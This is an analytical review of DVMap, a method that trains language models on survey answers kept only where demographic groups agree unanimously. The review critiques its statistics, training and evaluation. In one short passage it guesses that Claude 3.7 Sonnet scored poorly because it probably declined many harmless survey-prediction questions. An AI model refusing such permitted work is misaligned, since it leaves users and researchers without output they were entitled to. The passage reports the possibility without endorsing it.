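# Consensus within demographic groups as a target for pluralistic AI alignment

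## Background: how survey answers become a target for AI alignment

Survey answers are one record of what people value, and developers can train a language model to reproduce them. But people disagree, even within narrow demographic groups. Two married Catholic women of the same age, income and schooling, living in the same country, may give opposite answers when an interviewer asks whether men make better political leaders. Developers therefore have to choose whether a model should learn from everyone's answers or only from those of groups that agree. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach and discards a group's answer to a question whenever its members differ. Whether that is sensible depends on what the model is for.

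### Alignment, and three ways to make it plural

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system act in keeping with human intentions and values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the differences between people as noise, even though those differences carry information. Pluralistic alignment aims to serve people whose values differ without fitting the system to one set of preferences. It requires an alignment target, meaning the answers, or the distribution of answers, that developers train the model to match and test it against.

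Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism, which are easiest to tell apart on a single question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the hypothetical question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all three positions. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. This form suits advice, where a person benefits from seeing several views before choosing. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and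 a careless choice gives a fringe view the same standing as a serious one.

A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should take a position on the streets that follows from that priority. The perspective can be an ethical theory, a single value or a group of people. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a population may be divided over a hard case that a theory may settle. They also warn that broad attributes reduce the people they describe to stereotypes.

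A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. Over many runs it would favour broad expansion half the time and the existing arrangement one time in five. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $g$ the group of people in view, and $P_M$ and $P_H$ are the probabilities of that answer from the model and from the humans. This is the natural aim for simulating a population or piloting a survey. It has obvious costs elsewhere. A model that matches frequencies will voice a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it, and its randomness is unwelcome wherever developers need to control behaviour tightly.

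A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. One that lists every view people hold may not reflect how common each view is, and one that changes its answer on request may reproduce a caricature of the people it was told to represent. Wu and Bodhwani class DVMap as steerable because the model receives a demographic profile and must return the answer that fits it. That classification doesn't specify which answer fits when people with the same profile disagree.

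### Whose answers define success

Researchers must also choose what $g$ stands for in the formula above. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three kinds of human reference: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup that researchers define by social or demographic attributes. The same survey can supply all three, but a model can match one, such as a national average, and miss another, such as an estimate for women over 65.

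In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The average across both groups is 50% for both the humans and the model, so the overall match is perfect even though the model is off by 60 percentage points in each group. A good score on a national average therefore doesn't show that a model is accurate about the groups within it.

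But defining groups more narrowly makes the estimates less reliable, because each added attribute leaves fewer respondents in the group. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, found that researchers frequently leave the target population underdefined.

### The World Values Survey

Much of the research on model values takes its human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), an academic programme that began in 1981 and runs in waves of several years. *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, documentation from the German social-science archive GESIS, lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories for the survey's seventh wave.

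The World Values Survey covers adults of any citizenship who have lived in a private household in the country for at least six months. 16- and 17-year-olds may be included where they can vote. National teams draw probability samples with a required effective size, which is the number of respondents discounted for the sampling design. The requirement is 1,200 in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million people, and 1,500 or more in large and diverse ones such as China, Russia and the United States. Most interviews take place face to face. Each national team is asked to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. For India, GESIS lists only Hindi.

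Wave 7 of the World Values Survey is labeled 2017–2022, but the actual dates vary widely by country. Americans answered by web or telephone in April and May 2017. Fieldwork ran from July to October 2018 in China, from March to September 2022 in Britain, and in June and July 2023 in India. The European Values Study, the sister project, reported in its notice *new dataset versions* that wave 7 closed with a final update in April 2024. The World Values Survey had already begun wave 8 in January 2024 and planned to run it through 2026. A model that learns "American" values from wave 7 therefore learns from answers given in the spring of 2017.

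The master questionnaire of the World Values Survey begins with questions about how important family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion are in the respondent's life, each rated on a four-step scale from "very important" to "not at all important". Respondents later agree or disagree with statements, such as that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and that having children is a duty towards society. Other questions cover happiness, trust in strangers, confidence in the police, and satisfaction with household finances on a scale from 1 to 10. Interviewers must explain that there are no right or wrong answers. They do not read out "don't know" as an option, but they record it if a respondent volunteers it. The demographic questions come near the end.

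Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, note that the survey has been widely used in publications for decades, so current models were very probably trained on both its questions and its results. They used the European Social Survey instead for that reason.

### Measuring agreement in a group

A demographic cell is the set of all respondents who match on every recorded attribute, for instance country, age band, sex and religion. Its modal answer to a question is the one that most members give. The mode alone says nothing about how many members gave some other answer, so researchers also measure the spread, often with Shannon entropy:

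$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the cell that gives answer $k$, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and an answer that nobody gives contributes nothing.

Take a cell of ten people. If all ten say "very important", the only share is 1, and since $\ln 1 = 0$, the entropy is 0. If seven say "very important" and three say "rather important",

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61.$$

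If a cell divides equally among three answers, $H = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The maximum $H$ for $K$ possible answers is $\ln K$, or about 0.69 for two answers and 1.39 for four.

Two properties of entropy matter when using it as a filter. It rises steeply from zero: a single dissenter among ten already gives 0.33, and the 7-to-3 split, which most people would call a clear majority, is at 88% of the maximum for two answers. Entropy also ignores what the answers are. If the three dissenters had said "not at all important", the result would still be 0.61, even though the cell would then contain a clash of values rather than a difference of emphasis.

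The maximum entropy also rises with the number of answer options, so a raw entropy figure is hard to interpret without knowing that number. Zhu and colleagues give $H = 1.09$ as an example of nearly uniform answers, which fits a question with three options. On a four-option question, answers split 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% would have nearly the same entropy, 1.06.

### Why national labels came to seem too coarse

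Early attempts to give models a wider range of values mostly worked by country. A developer would prompt a model to answer like a Japanese person, or train it on text from one culture. Zhu and colleagues object that this hides disagreement within each country, and report that nearly half of the WVS questions have an entropy above 1.0 among American respondents. Given the arithmetic above, that figure shows that the answers vary widely, but Americans may still have a majority view on those questions.

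*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and chose among four responses to each, three of which the researchers had selected to differ in the values they expressed. For example, one reply to a grieving person might focus on faith and another on time and healing. The researchers placed every participant on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from concern with security to concern with self-expression. In all five countries, most people fell near the middle, but a substantial share landed in each of the four corners. The 21 language models the researchers tested in English clustered almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive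 corner and matched only 41% of individual preferences. A single "Brazilian" or "French" setting would likewise miss much of the variation within that country.

Social scientists have long disagreed about how much values differ by nation. According to Wightman and colleagues' review of the dispute, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) hold that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) defend the nation as a powerful cultural unit whose effect exceeds that of demographic differences within it. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* provides narrower support for the first view, finding that in most cases the everyday examples people attach to a value also varied more within countries than between them.

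Country still matters, though. Wightman and colleagues scored how closely the answers of each of 50,116 respondents from 30 countries matched those of ten commercial models. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in those scores, depending on the model, which was at least about as much as 15 socio-demographic variables combined. Reweighting the national samples to the same demographic mix barely narrowed the gaps between countries. But for most of the models, country mattered much less on a set of 21 questions about abstract personal values.

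Country and all 15 variables together explained between 28% and 43% of the variation, and this combined figure is the most relevant one for demographic cells. The scores measure distance from a model, so they are only an indirect guide to how people's values differ from each other. Still, more than half of the variation remained unexplained after accounting for country, religion, education, income and a dozen other variables, so narrower cells probably contain a good deal of disagreement too.

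### What people think and what a system should do

*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) takes up a distinction the philosopher Iason Gabriel drew in 2020 between the technical question of how to train values into a model and the normative question of which values it should have. Survey data help with the technical question but do not settle the normative one, and the same answers can be a good target for one task and a poor one for another. Suppose every member of a cell agrees that men make better political leaders. A model built to predict how these people will answer a poll should predict that they will agree. But their unanimity does not settle whether an assistant should advise a young woman from that cell on the basis of that belief.

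Some survey questions are not about values. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset built from the combined World and European surveys, sorts questions into prescriptive ones about what people ought to do, descriptive ones about how the world is (such as whether elections are fair), and "primitive" ones about personal habits such as attendance at religious services. It kept only the prescriptive ones, which removed 18 of 59 groups of questions. The 16 questions that Zhu and colleagues train on include five that their table labels as perceptions, among them happiness, financial satisfaction and corruption in the respondent's country. It may be useful to know that a cell unanimously thinks corruption is widespread, but that doesn't tell an assistant how to behave.

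Sorting the questions gets the subject matter right, but a respondent's belief about what people ought to do is still a fact about the respondent. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies David Hume's point that factual premises cannot entail a conclusion about what ought to be without a further normative premise. More data cannot supply that premise. The paper argues that developers don't avoid the problem by assuming a moral framework and using the data only to fill in its details, because choosing the framework is itself a normative commitment. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out building a target from survey answers. Anyone who does so needs to give a reason why those answers should guide the system, and such reasons may exist.

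A developer who builds norms into an AI system needs a reason that the people affected could accept, and such a reason is hard to find. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) starts from the observation that reasonable people differ widely over which considerations matter and how much. When a developer builds one side's norms into a system that everyone uses, that side may gain an authority over the rest that nobody has justified.

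## How consensus filtering works and the case for it

Consensus filtering keeps a demographic cell's answer to a question only if the respondents in that cell agree. The case for it is mostly practical. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model learns the link between people's circumstances and their values more accurately if its examples don't contradict each other. They don't argue that people who agree have a better claim to guide an AI system than people who differ. They published their method, DVMap (High-Consensus Demographic-Value Mapping), in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

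### From survey records to unanimous cells

Zhu and colleagues describe each respondent to wave 7 of the World Values Survey by 11 attributes. Five are social (country, sex, age, marital status and whether the person has children), three are economic (household income, employment status and whether the person works for the government), and three are cultural (education, religion and the language spoken at home). Some of these are coarse. Age has five bands, so a 36-year-old and a 50-year-old both count as "middle adulthood", and income has three levels instead of the survey's ten. The attribute they call "occupation" records only employment status, so an accountant and a bus driver who both work full time have the same value.

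The training data cover ten countries: Brazil, Canada, China, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Zhu and colleagues chose them using the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries on roughly the same two scales that Zhang and colleagues used for individuals. The ten include at least one country from each quarter of the map.

They then chose 16 questions that stand alone and overlap little. Six are the survey's opening questions about what is important in the respondent's life, from family to religion. The other ten cover making one's parents proud, men as political leaders, homosexual couples as parents, happiness, satisfaction with life, satisfaction with household finances, trust in people one knows, confidence in the police, corruption, and personal security.

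The filter keeps a pair of a profile and a question only if everyone with that profile gave the same answer to the question. Any entropy in the answers ($H > 0$) disqualifies the pair, so one dissenter among twenty is enough to remove it. Suppose three retired Orthodox widows in Russia share a profile. All three say that family is very important, but one has less confidence in the police than the other two. The filter keeps their answer about family and discards their answers about the police.

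Zhu and colleagues report that about 32.8% of the samples had overlapping profiles and that the filter removed about 9.2% as divergent. A profile with only one respondent passes automatically, since a single answer has zero entropy. The final corpus has 56,152 samples, each with a profile, a question and one answer.

For questions with a ten-point scale, such as satisfaction with life, Zhu and colleagues also group the answers into low, medium and high. They describe this step after the filter. If they also ran it after the filter, ratings of 8 and 9 counted as disagreement, even though both would probably have been grouped as "high".

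### Training a model on the filtered answers

The prompt instructs the model to play a person with a given profile and answer in three steps: consider how the question bears on the person's attributes, give a reason for or against each answer option, and pick the option that suits the person best. Zhu and colleagues call this structured chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

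In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked whether a highly educated, non-religious Chinese woman has made it a main goal in life to make her parents proud. The untrained model infers from her education and lack of religion that she would reject her family's expectations. After training, the model reasons that in a Confucian culture she can be independent and still honour her parents.

The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that developers often use for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, eight in DVMap's case, and each output receives a reward:

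$$r = \mathbb{I}(\hat{y} = y) + \beta \, r_{\text{format}}.$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ is the recorded one. The first term is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The second adds a reward for following the required format. Neither term directly rewards the quality of the reasoning.

GRPO then compares each output's reward with those of the other outputs in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

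Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the eight outputs, $s$ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and $A_i$ is the advantage of output $i$, meaning how much better it did than the group average. Suppose the recorded answer is "agree" and two of the eight outputs choose it. Leaving the format reward aside, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two matching outputs each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. If six of the eight had matched, the figures would be +0.58 and −1.73, so a matching output gets a larger advantage when fewer outputs match.

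Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For each output $o_i$ to a prompt $x$, it tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ compares how likely the output is under the updated model and under the version that generated it. Clipping limits how much the model can gain from a single update. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, making a good output more than 20% more likely brings no further benefit in that step. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that if all the outputs are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns essentially nothing from that prompt. DVMap therefore learns mainly from questions on which the model's answers vary.

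The reward gives no partial credit, so if the recorded answer is "strongly agree", the model gets no more for answering "agree" than for answering "strongly disagree". Zhu and colleagues defend this by arguing that a language model already represents "agree" as close to "strongly agree", so the reward only has to identify the recorded answer. But a 7-to-3 majority, if the filter let it through, would also train the model in the same way as a unanimous cell.

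### How well the trained model predicts answers

Zhu and colleagues built three test sets. One has 6,240 samples from the ten training countries, with profiles that do not appear in training. Another has 7,973 samples from eight other countries. The third has 7,340 samples on seven new questions.

The evaluation uses three measures. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the record exactly. Likert consistency gives partial credit for close answers, so an answer one step off on a four-point scale scores 0.67. Wasserstein distance compares the overall mix of predicted answers with the real mix by measuring how much of one would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. If half of the respondents say "very important" and half say "rather important", a model that always predicts "very important" has a distance of 0.5. Each cell in the test from the training countries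 has only one answer, so a low distance there means that the mix is about right across many profiles, but it cannot show that the model predicts how divided any one group is.

On new profiles from the training countries, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DVMap reached 48.6% accuracy, against 48.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 45.1% for DeepSeek-v3.2, a much larger Chinese model. The trained model is tied with GPT-4o, since the gap is about six answers out of 6,240, but its lead over DeepSeek is too large to be due to sampling chance. It also had the lowest Wasserstein distance of the nine models compared, at 0.132. These are good results for a small model, but it still missed the recorded answer more than half the time, and neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek was trained on these cells.

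The comparison with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks unreliable. Claude scored 26.9% on accuracy and 46.4% on Likert consistency, while every other model scored about 80% or more on consistency. Random guessing on a four-point scale would usually do better than 46.4%, so Claude probably declined many of the questions or answered them in the wrong format.

The model's accuracy varied a good deal by question and was lower where opinion was more divided, with a correlation of −0.857 between a question's entropy and accuracy. Zhu and colleagues conclude that controversial values are harder to align with. A simpler reading is that the model does best where most people give the same answer regardless of their profile.

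In the eight new countries (Australia, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Türkiye and Vietnam), training improved accuracy at every model size, by 16.2 percentage points at 0.6 billion parameters, 10.7 at 1.7 billion, 2.8 at 4 billion and 5.3 at 8 billion. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B improved from 36.9% to 48.4%.

Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that values depend largely on personal attributes that have similar effects across countries. The gains do show that the training is useful outside the ten countries, but they could have a less interesting explanation. If the tests for the eight countries used the same 16 questions, as the design implies, a model could improve by learning the most common answer to each question worldwide. For example, people in most places say that family is very important, and a model can learn that without understanding demographics.

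The test with new questions is more informative, because a model can't rely on having learned the usual answers. Here the results were mixed:

| New question | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the courts | +13.0 |
| Number of state authorities involved in corruption | +3.2 |
| Having children as a duty to society | +1.1 |
| Robberies in the neighbourhood | +1.0 |
| Independence as a quality to teach children | +0.5 |
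| Hard work as a quality to teach children | 0.0 |
| Trust in people met for the first time | −6.0 |

The large gain is on the question about courts, which closely resembles a training question about confidence in the police. The loss is on the question about trust in strangers, which resembles a training question about trust in people one knows. Zhu and colleagues think the model learned to expect high trust and wrongly applied this to strangers. The simple average gain across the seven questions is 1.8 points, and without the question about courts it is almost zero. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the Wasserstein distance on new questions became slightly worse. So there is little evidence that the model learned a connection between demographics and values that it can apply to new topics.

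Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the model overreacts to a single attribute. In 5,446 samples, they switched only the person's income between high and low. Before training, the model readily changed its prediction. In their example, its prediction for a retired Russian widow changes from "rather happy" to "very happy" when her income is switched to high. After training, it keeps to "rather happy" and gives her widowhood as a reason. Training made such changes considerably rarer across questions on non-financial topics such as religion and trust.

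They interpret this as the model weighing the whole profile, but the model might also be giving too little weight to income. The test can't distinguish the two because it doesn't compare the predictions with how richer and poorer respondents actually answer. The written reasoning isn't reliable evidence either, since in the low-income version of the same example, the trained model describes the retired widow as managing a private business.

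### How much of the gain comes from the filter

The most direct evidence for filtering comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method and leaves the rest in place. Zhu and colleagues ran several with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One tested the filter by adding cells with some disagreement to the training data and treating the majority's answer as correct.

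| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Likert consistency | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.3% | 82.2% | 0.158 |
| No training, structured prompt | 43.5% | 82.1% | 0.166 |
| Training with free reasoning | 46.2% | 83.2% | 0.151 |
| Training with partial credit for near misses | 46.3% | 83.4% | 0.155 |
| Training with majority answers included | 46.5% | 83.1% | 0.149 |
| Full DVMap, unanimous cells only | 47.9% | 83.7% | 0.142 |

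The full method gains 3.6 points over the untrained model. Training with the majority answers included gains 2.2 points, so the filter adds the other 1.4. The structured reasoning and the all-or-nothing reward each add slightly more, at 1.7 and 1.6 points.

Chance could account for much of the 1.4-point difference. Zhu and colleagues give one figure for each version and no margin of error, and reinforcement learning gives somewhat different results each time. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a larger model of the same family with GRPO on programming problems. The final scores of four runs on the same clean data had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Scores should vary less on a test with thousands of questions than on their 90-problem test, but confidence in the filter's effect would still require repeated runs. The comparison also favours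 the filter because the test cells from the training countries had passed it.

Zhu and colleagues tested only the two extremes, not a threshold in between, such as keeping every cell in which at least 80% agree. A milder filter might therefore do as well as strict unanimity, or better.

### The argument for discarding disagreement

Whatever the exact size of the effect, there is a reasonable argument behind the method. It has four premises:

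1. People in the same country differ widely in their values.
2. A detailed demographic profile predicts a person's values better than the country alone does.
3. If people with the same profile still disagree, the cause is something that the profile leaves out.
4. A model learns how profiles relate to values better from consistent answers, and what it learns carries over to people it has not seen.

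If all four are true, a developer who wants a model to predict values from demographics should use detailed profiles and leave out the cells whose members disagree with each other.

The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues makes it hard to dispute that people in the same country differ, and no one in the debate seems to think that Americans or Indians share a single outlook.

To support the claim that detailed profiles predict answers better, Zhu and colleagues used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the respondents by an attribute, such as religion, so that people in the same branch answer more alike. An attribute is important if splitting by it makes answers within each branch much more alike. By this measure, religion, income or occupation often mattered considerably more than country for particular questions.

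That comparison probably understates the role of country. Almost everyone who speaks Japanese at home lives in Japan, so a tree that splits by language has already separated out the Japanese, and the difference is attributed to language. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, country explained at least about as much as 15 other variables put together. The argument for filtering can hold even if country is important, because it requires only that adding religion, income and the other variables to country improves the prediction, as it did in the same study.

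The case for consensus filtering depends mostly on a claim about why people with identical profiles still disagree. Two women with the same profile might disagree about whether men make better political leaders because one had a mother who held office, or because the other belongs to a much stricter parish. The profile includes neither fact, so the model can't distinguish the two women from the prompt. Zhu and colleagues describe such cases as noise from latent variables, meaning influences that the data don't record.

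DVMap's structured reasoning makes the problem worse because the model has to explain each answer by the person's attributes. If both women's answers stayed in the training data, training would reward the model for using the same religion and schooling to explain why one woman agrees and why the other disagrees. At least one of these explanations would be false, because the difference between their answers has some other source. Removing the pair avoids training the model to give such explanations. This seems to be the best reason for the filter, and it applies to any method that requires a model to justify a prediction from a profile.

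The argument is weakest where it assumes that disagreement is noise if the profile does not explain it, because influences the profile does not record can still shape people's values. If the women differ because of how their mothers lived, both answers are accurate, and so is the statement that women with this profile are divided. Leaving out the pair is sensible if the aim is to isolate the effect of the recorded attributes, but less clearly so if the aim is to represent the group.

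### Whether clean labels teach better

The idea that a model learns more from answers people agree on is much older than DVMap. It comes from language annotation, in which researchers pay people to label texts (for example, as sad or politically biased) and train a program on the labels. When annotators disagreed, researchers usually took the majority label or asked an expert to decide.

In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman proposed that researchers remove items on which annotators disagree from their test data. They assumed that all annotators agree on easy items and that each in effect flips a coin on hard ones, so only the easy items have trustworthy labels. But annotators can also agree on a hard item by chance, which makes it look easy. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with both labels equally common, up to 125 of those agreements,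 or nearly 14%, could be luck. Chance agreement is much rarer with five annotators.

In *Learning with Annotation Noise* (2009), the same researchers, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, showed mathematically that training on hard items can cause a program to make mistakes on easy ones, a problem they called hard case bias. For a program that minimises its number of errors, the worst-case bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the number of items $N$ grows. With 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, they could not rule out a bias of about 1%. For the voted perceptron, a learning algorithm widely used at the time, the bias might not shrink at all. They suggested removing as many hard items as possible from the training data too, which requires more than one annotator per item.

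In *Difficult Cases*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) found that removing hard cases from training data had a modest effect. They had 20 people mark whether words in a text were related in meaning to earlier words. A program trained only on the easy cases classified 78.1% of new easy cases correctly, compared with 76.4% when the hard cases were added. On hard test cases, the program trained on both kinds did slightly better, at 65.4% against 64.3%. Filtering therefore improved performance on easy cases but reduced it on hard ones, and a test made up only of easy cases would not have shown the reduction.

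Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, tested consensus filtering on five language tasks. Removing items with low agreement helped significantly in four of them, often most on the hard test cases. The score for deciding whether one sentence follows from another rose from 0.513 to 0.543. They also tried soft labels, which keep every answer the annotators gave and weight each by how many annotators chose it, and found no systematic benefit.

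This is the best precedent for DVMap, but it supports a moderate filter. When Jamison and Gurevych used a stricter cutoff, results were worse than with no filter in every task where they tried it. The score for detecting biased language dropped from 0.236 to 0.140 because too few training examples were left. DVMap's cutoff is the strictest possible, but it removed only a small part of the data, so a shortage of examples is less of a concern.

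Annotation labels and survey answers also mean different things. An annotator who labels a headline is judging the headline, and a researcher can at least hope that there is a right answer, whereas a survey respondent who says that religion is very important in her life is describing herself. Even for annotation, Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that the usual practice assumes a single truth and overlooks genuine variation, which can come from subjectivity or from several plausible answers.

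More recent evidence on reinforcement learning itself is divided. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined earlier reports that models learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed those, a model trained only on wrong answers scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the model scored 1.5 points lower.

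They also corrected a set of 600 training examples for writing database queries, 62% of which contained human errors. Training on the corrected set gave accuracy 5 to 12 points higher than training on the original. Other researchers' noise-tolerant algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO. The loss at 10% noise is close to the 1.4 points that Zhu and colleagues gained by removing 9.2% of their samples. The tasks are too different for this match to be strong evidence, but it makes an effect of that size believable.

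Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, explain why some wrong labels do more harm than others. Training reinforces a wrong label if the model sometimes produces that answer, but if it never does, no output earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the example. A mathematics problem has unlimited wrong answers, most of which the model will never produce, whereas a survey question has perhaps four options, and the model can easily produce any of them. An unrepresentative answer in survey data is therefore more likely to mislead the model than a random error in mathematics, which supports filtering.

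Plesner and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. They trained models to write short programs and deliberately corrupted the rewards. In one version they reversed the test results for all of a prompt's outputs at once, with probability $p$. This resembles a wrong survey label, which also affects all eight outputs together. Reversing the results turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so the average advantage is

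$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

With $p = 0.2$, the signal falls to 60% of its original strength but still points in the right direction. The average score stayed within one point of the noise-free result with up to 20% noise, and within about two points at 30%, though the true losses could be somewhat larger given the margins of error. When the researchers corrupted outputs separately instead of together, 10% noise appeared to lower the models' best scores more, by around four points.

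Together, the experiments make it plausible that contradictory answers harm training, and that at DVMap's level of disagreement they lower accuracy by a point or two. But the experiments all concern tasks in which some answers are simply wrong. The majority's answer in a divided cell is still the best single guess about a person with that profile, so including it should do less harm than including a false solution to an equation.

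DVMap's own tests provide evidence that the learning carries over to new people and new countries, at least on questions the model was trained on, but little evidence that it carries over to new topics.

### What the authors concede

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their survey data can't track changes in public opinion and may underrepresent some marginalised groups. They also call an 11-attribute profile a statistical abstraction. They say DVMap captures "sociological roles" based on what is typical of a group and leaves out individuals' traits and experiences.

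Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) consider this a more serious problem. They used the same survey to build IndieValueCatalog, a dataset for studying how well models reason about individuals' values. They warn that sorting people into fixed demographic categories may hide individual differences or even stereotype people. The filter adds to that risk because it removes cases where people with the same profile visibly differ. Zhu and colleagues do not list this risk among their limitations.

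Finally, they concede that a multiple-choice test can't measure how a model talks. A model may correctly predict that a devout Egyptian father would call religion very important, but write a crude imitation of him when asked to speak from his point of view.

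## Count the respondents behind each agreement

One person cannot disagree with herself on a single question. If a demographic cell has only one respondent, her answer has a share of 1, and

$$H = -1 \ln 1 = 0,$$

whatever she said. Under DVMap's rule, a cell in which one person called religion very important therefore counts the same as a cell in which thirty people did.

Profiles with 11 attributes make such cells very common. Leaving out religion and language, the categories that Zhu and colleagues use allow 77,760 different profiles in each country (2 sexes × 5 age bands × 6 marital statuses × 2 for children × 9 levels of education × 8 kinds of employment status × 3 types of employer × 3 income levels). Many of these profiles describe almost nobody, and people cluster in the common ones. But the World Values Survey sizes its samples to represent whole countries, and each of the ten training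 countries has only about 1,200 to 4,000 respondents.

### How much of the corpus rests on one person

About 32.8% of DVMap's samples have overlapping profiles, so the other 67.2% come from people whose profile nobody else shares. The filter removed about 9.2%, but it isn't clear what total that percentage refers to.

If the 9.2% removed by the filter is a percentage of all samples, 90.8% remain, and single-respondent samples make up 67.2/90.8 = 74% of them. If it is a percentage of the overlapping samples only, the filter removed 3.0% of the total, and single-respondent samples make up 67.2/97.0 = 69% of the remainder. So about seven in ten examples in the "high-consensus" corpus passed the filter because they had no second response to compare.

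The true share of single respondents could be higher, because these calculations count every respondent in a unanimous cell as a separate sample. If Zhu and colleagues instead merged each unanimous cell into one training example, single respondents would account for at least 82% or 85% of the corpus, depending on what the 9.2% means.

DVMap's corpus has 56,152 samples, roughly what 3,500 respondents would supply at 16 answers each, but the survey had far more respondents in the ten countries. *ACE-Align* (2026), which describes another method trained on the same survey, lists the number of respondents for seven of the countries, from 1,200 in Egypt to 2,609 in Great Britain. *Interdependent Diffusion* (2020) gives 1,762 for Brazil and 3,036 for China, and the World Database of Happiness' *European/World Values Survey (2021)* gives 4,018 for Canada. The total is 21,604 people, who would supply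 about 346,000 samples, or about 314,000 after removing 9.2%.

Skipped questions can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Most likely, Zhu and colleagues used only some of the respondents, although their paper describes no such step. If they drew that subsample before looking for shared profiles, some of the people who appear to be alone in their cell had matches elsewhere in the survey, possibly with the opposite answer. Zhu and colleagues have announced a public release of their code and dataset, and counting the respondents behind each profile would be a good first step for anyone who plans to reuse the corpus.

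### How often a divided group looks unanimous

The remaining quarter to a third of the corpus comes from cells in which at least two people gave the same answer. How much that agreement means depends on how many people were in the cell.

Suppose that a share $p_k$ of all the people with some profile would give answer $k$, and that the survey reaches $n$ of them at random. The chance that all $n$ give answer $k$ is $p_k$ multiplied by itself $n$ times. They can be unanimous on any of the answers, but only on one at a time, so the chances add up:

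$$P(\text{unanimous}) = \sum_k p_k^{\,n}.$$

Suppose that 60% of married Catholic women agree that men make better political leaders and 40% disagree. If the survey reaches two of them, the chance that they give the same answer is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so a group this divided passes the filter slightly more than half the time.

| How the whole group divides | 1 respondent | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
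| 99% / 1% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 90% / 10% | 100% | 82% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 80% / 20% | 100% | 68% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 60% / 40% | 100% | 52% | 8.8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| Four equal parts | 100% | 25% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The table gives the chance that a cell passes, which depends on sample size as well as agreement. Along each row, the group's opinions stay the same and only the number of people interviewed changes. With ten respondents, the 60/40 group almost never passes, and even a group in which nine out of ten people agree fails about two times in three.

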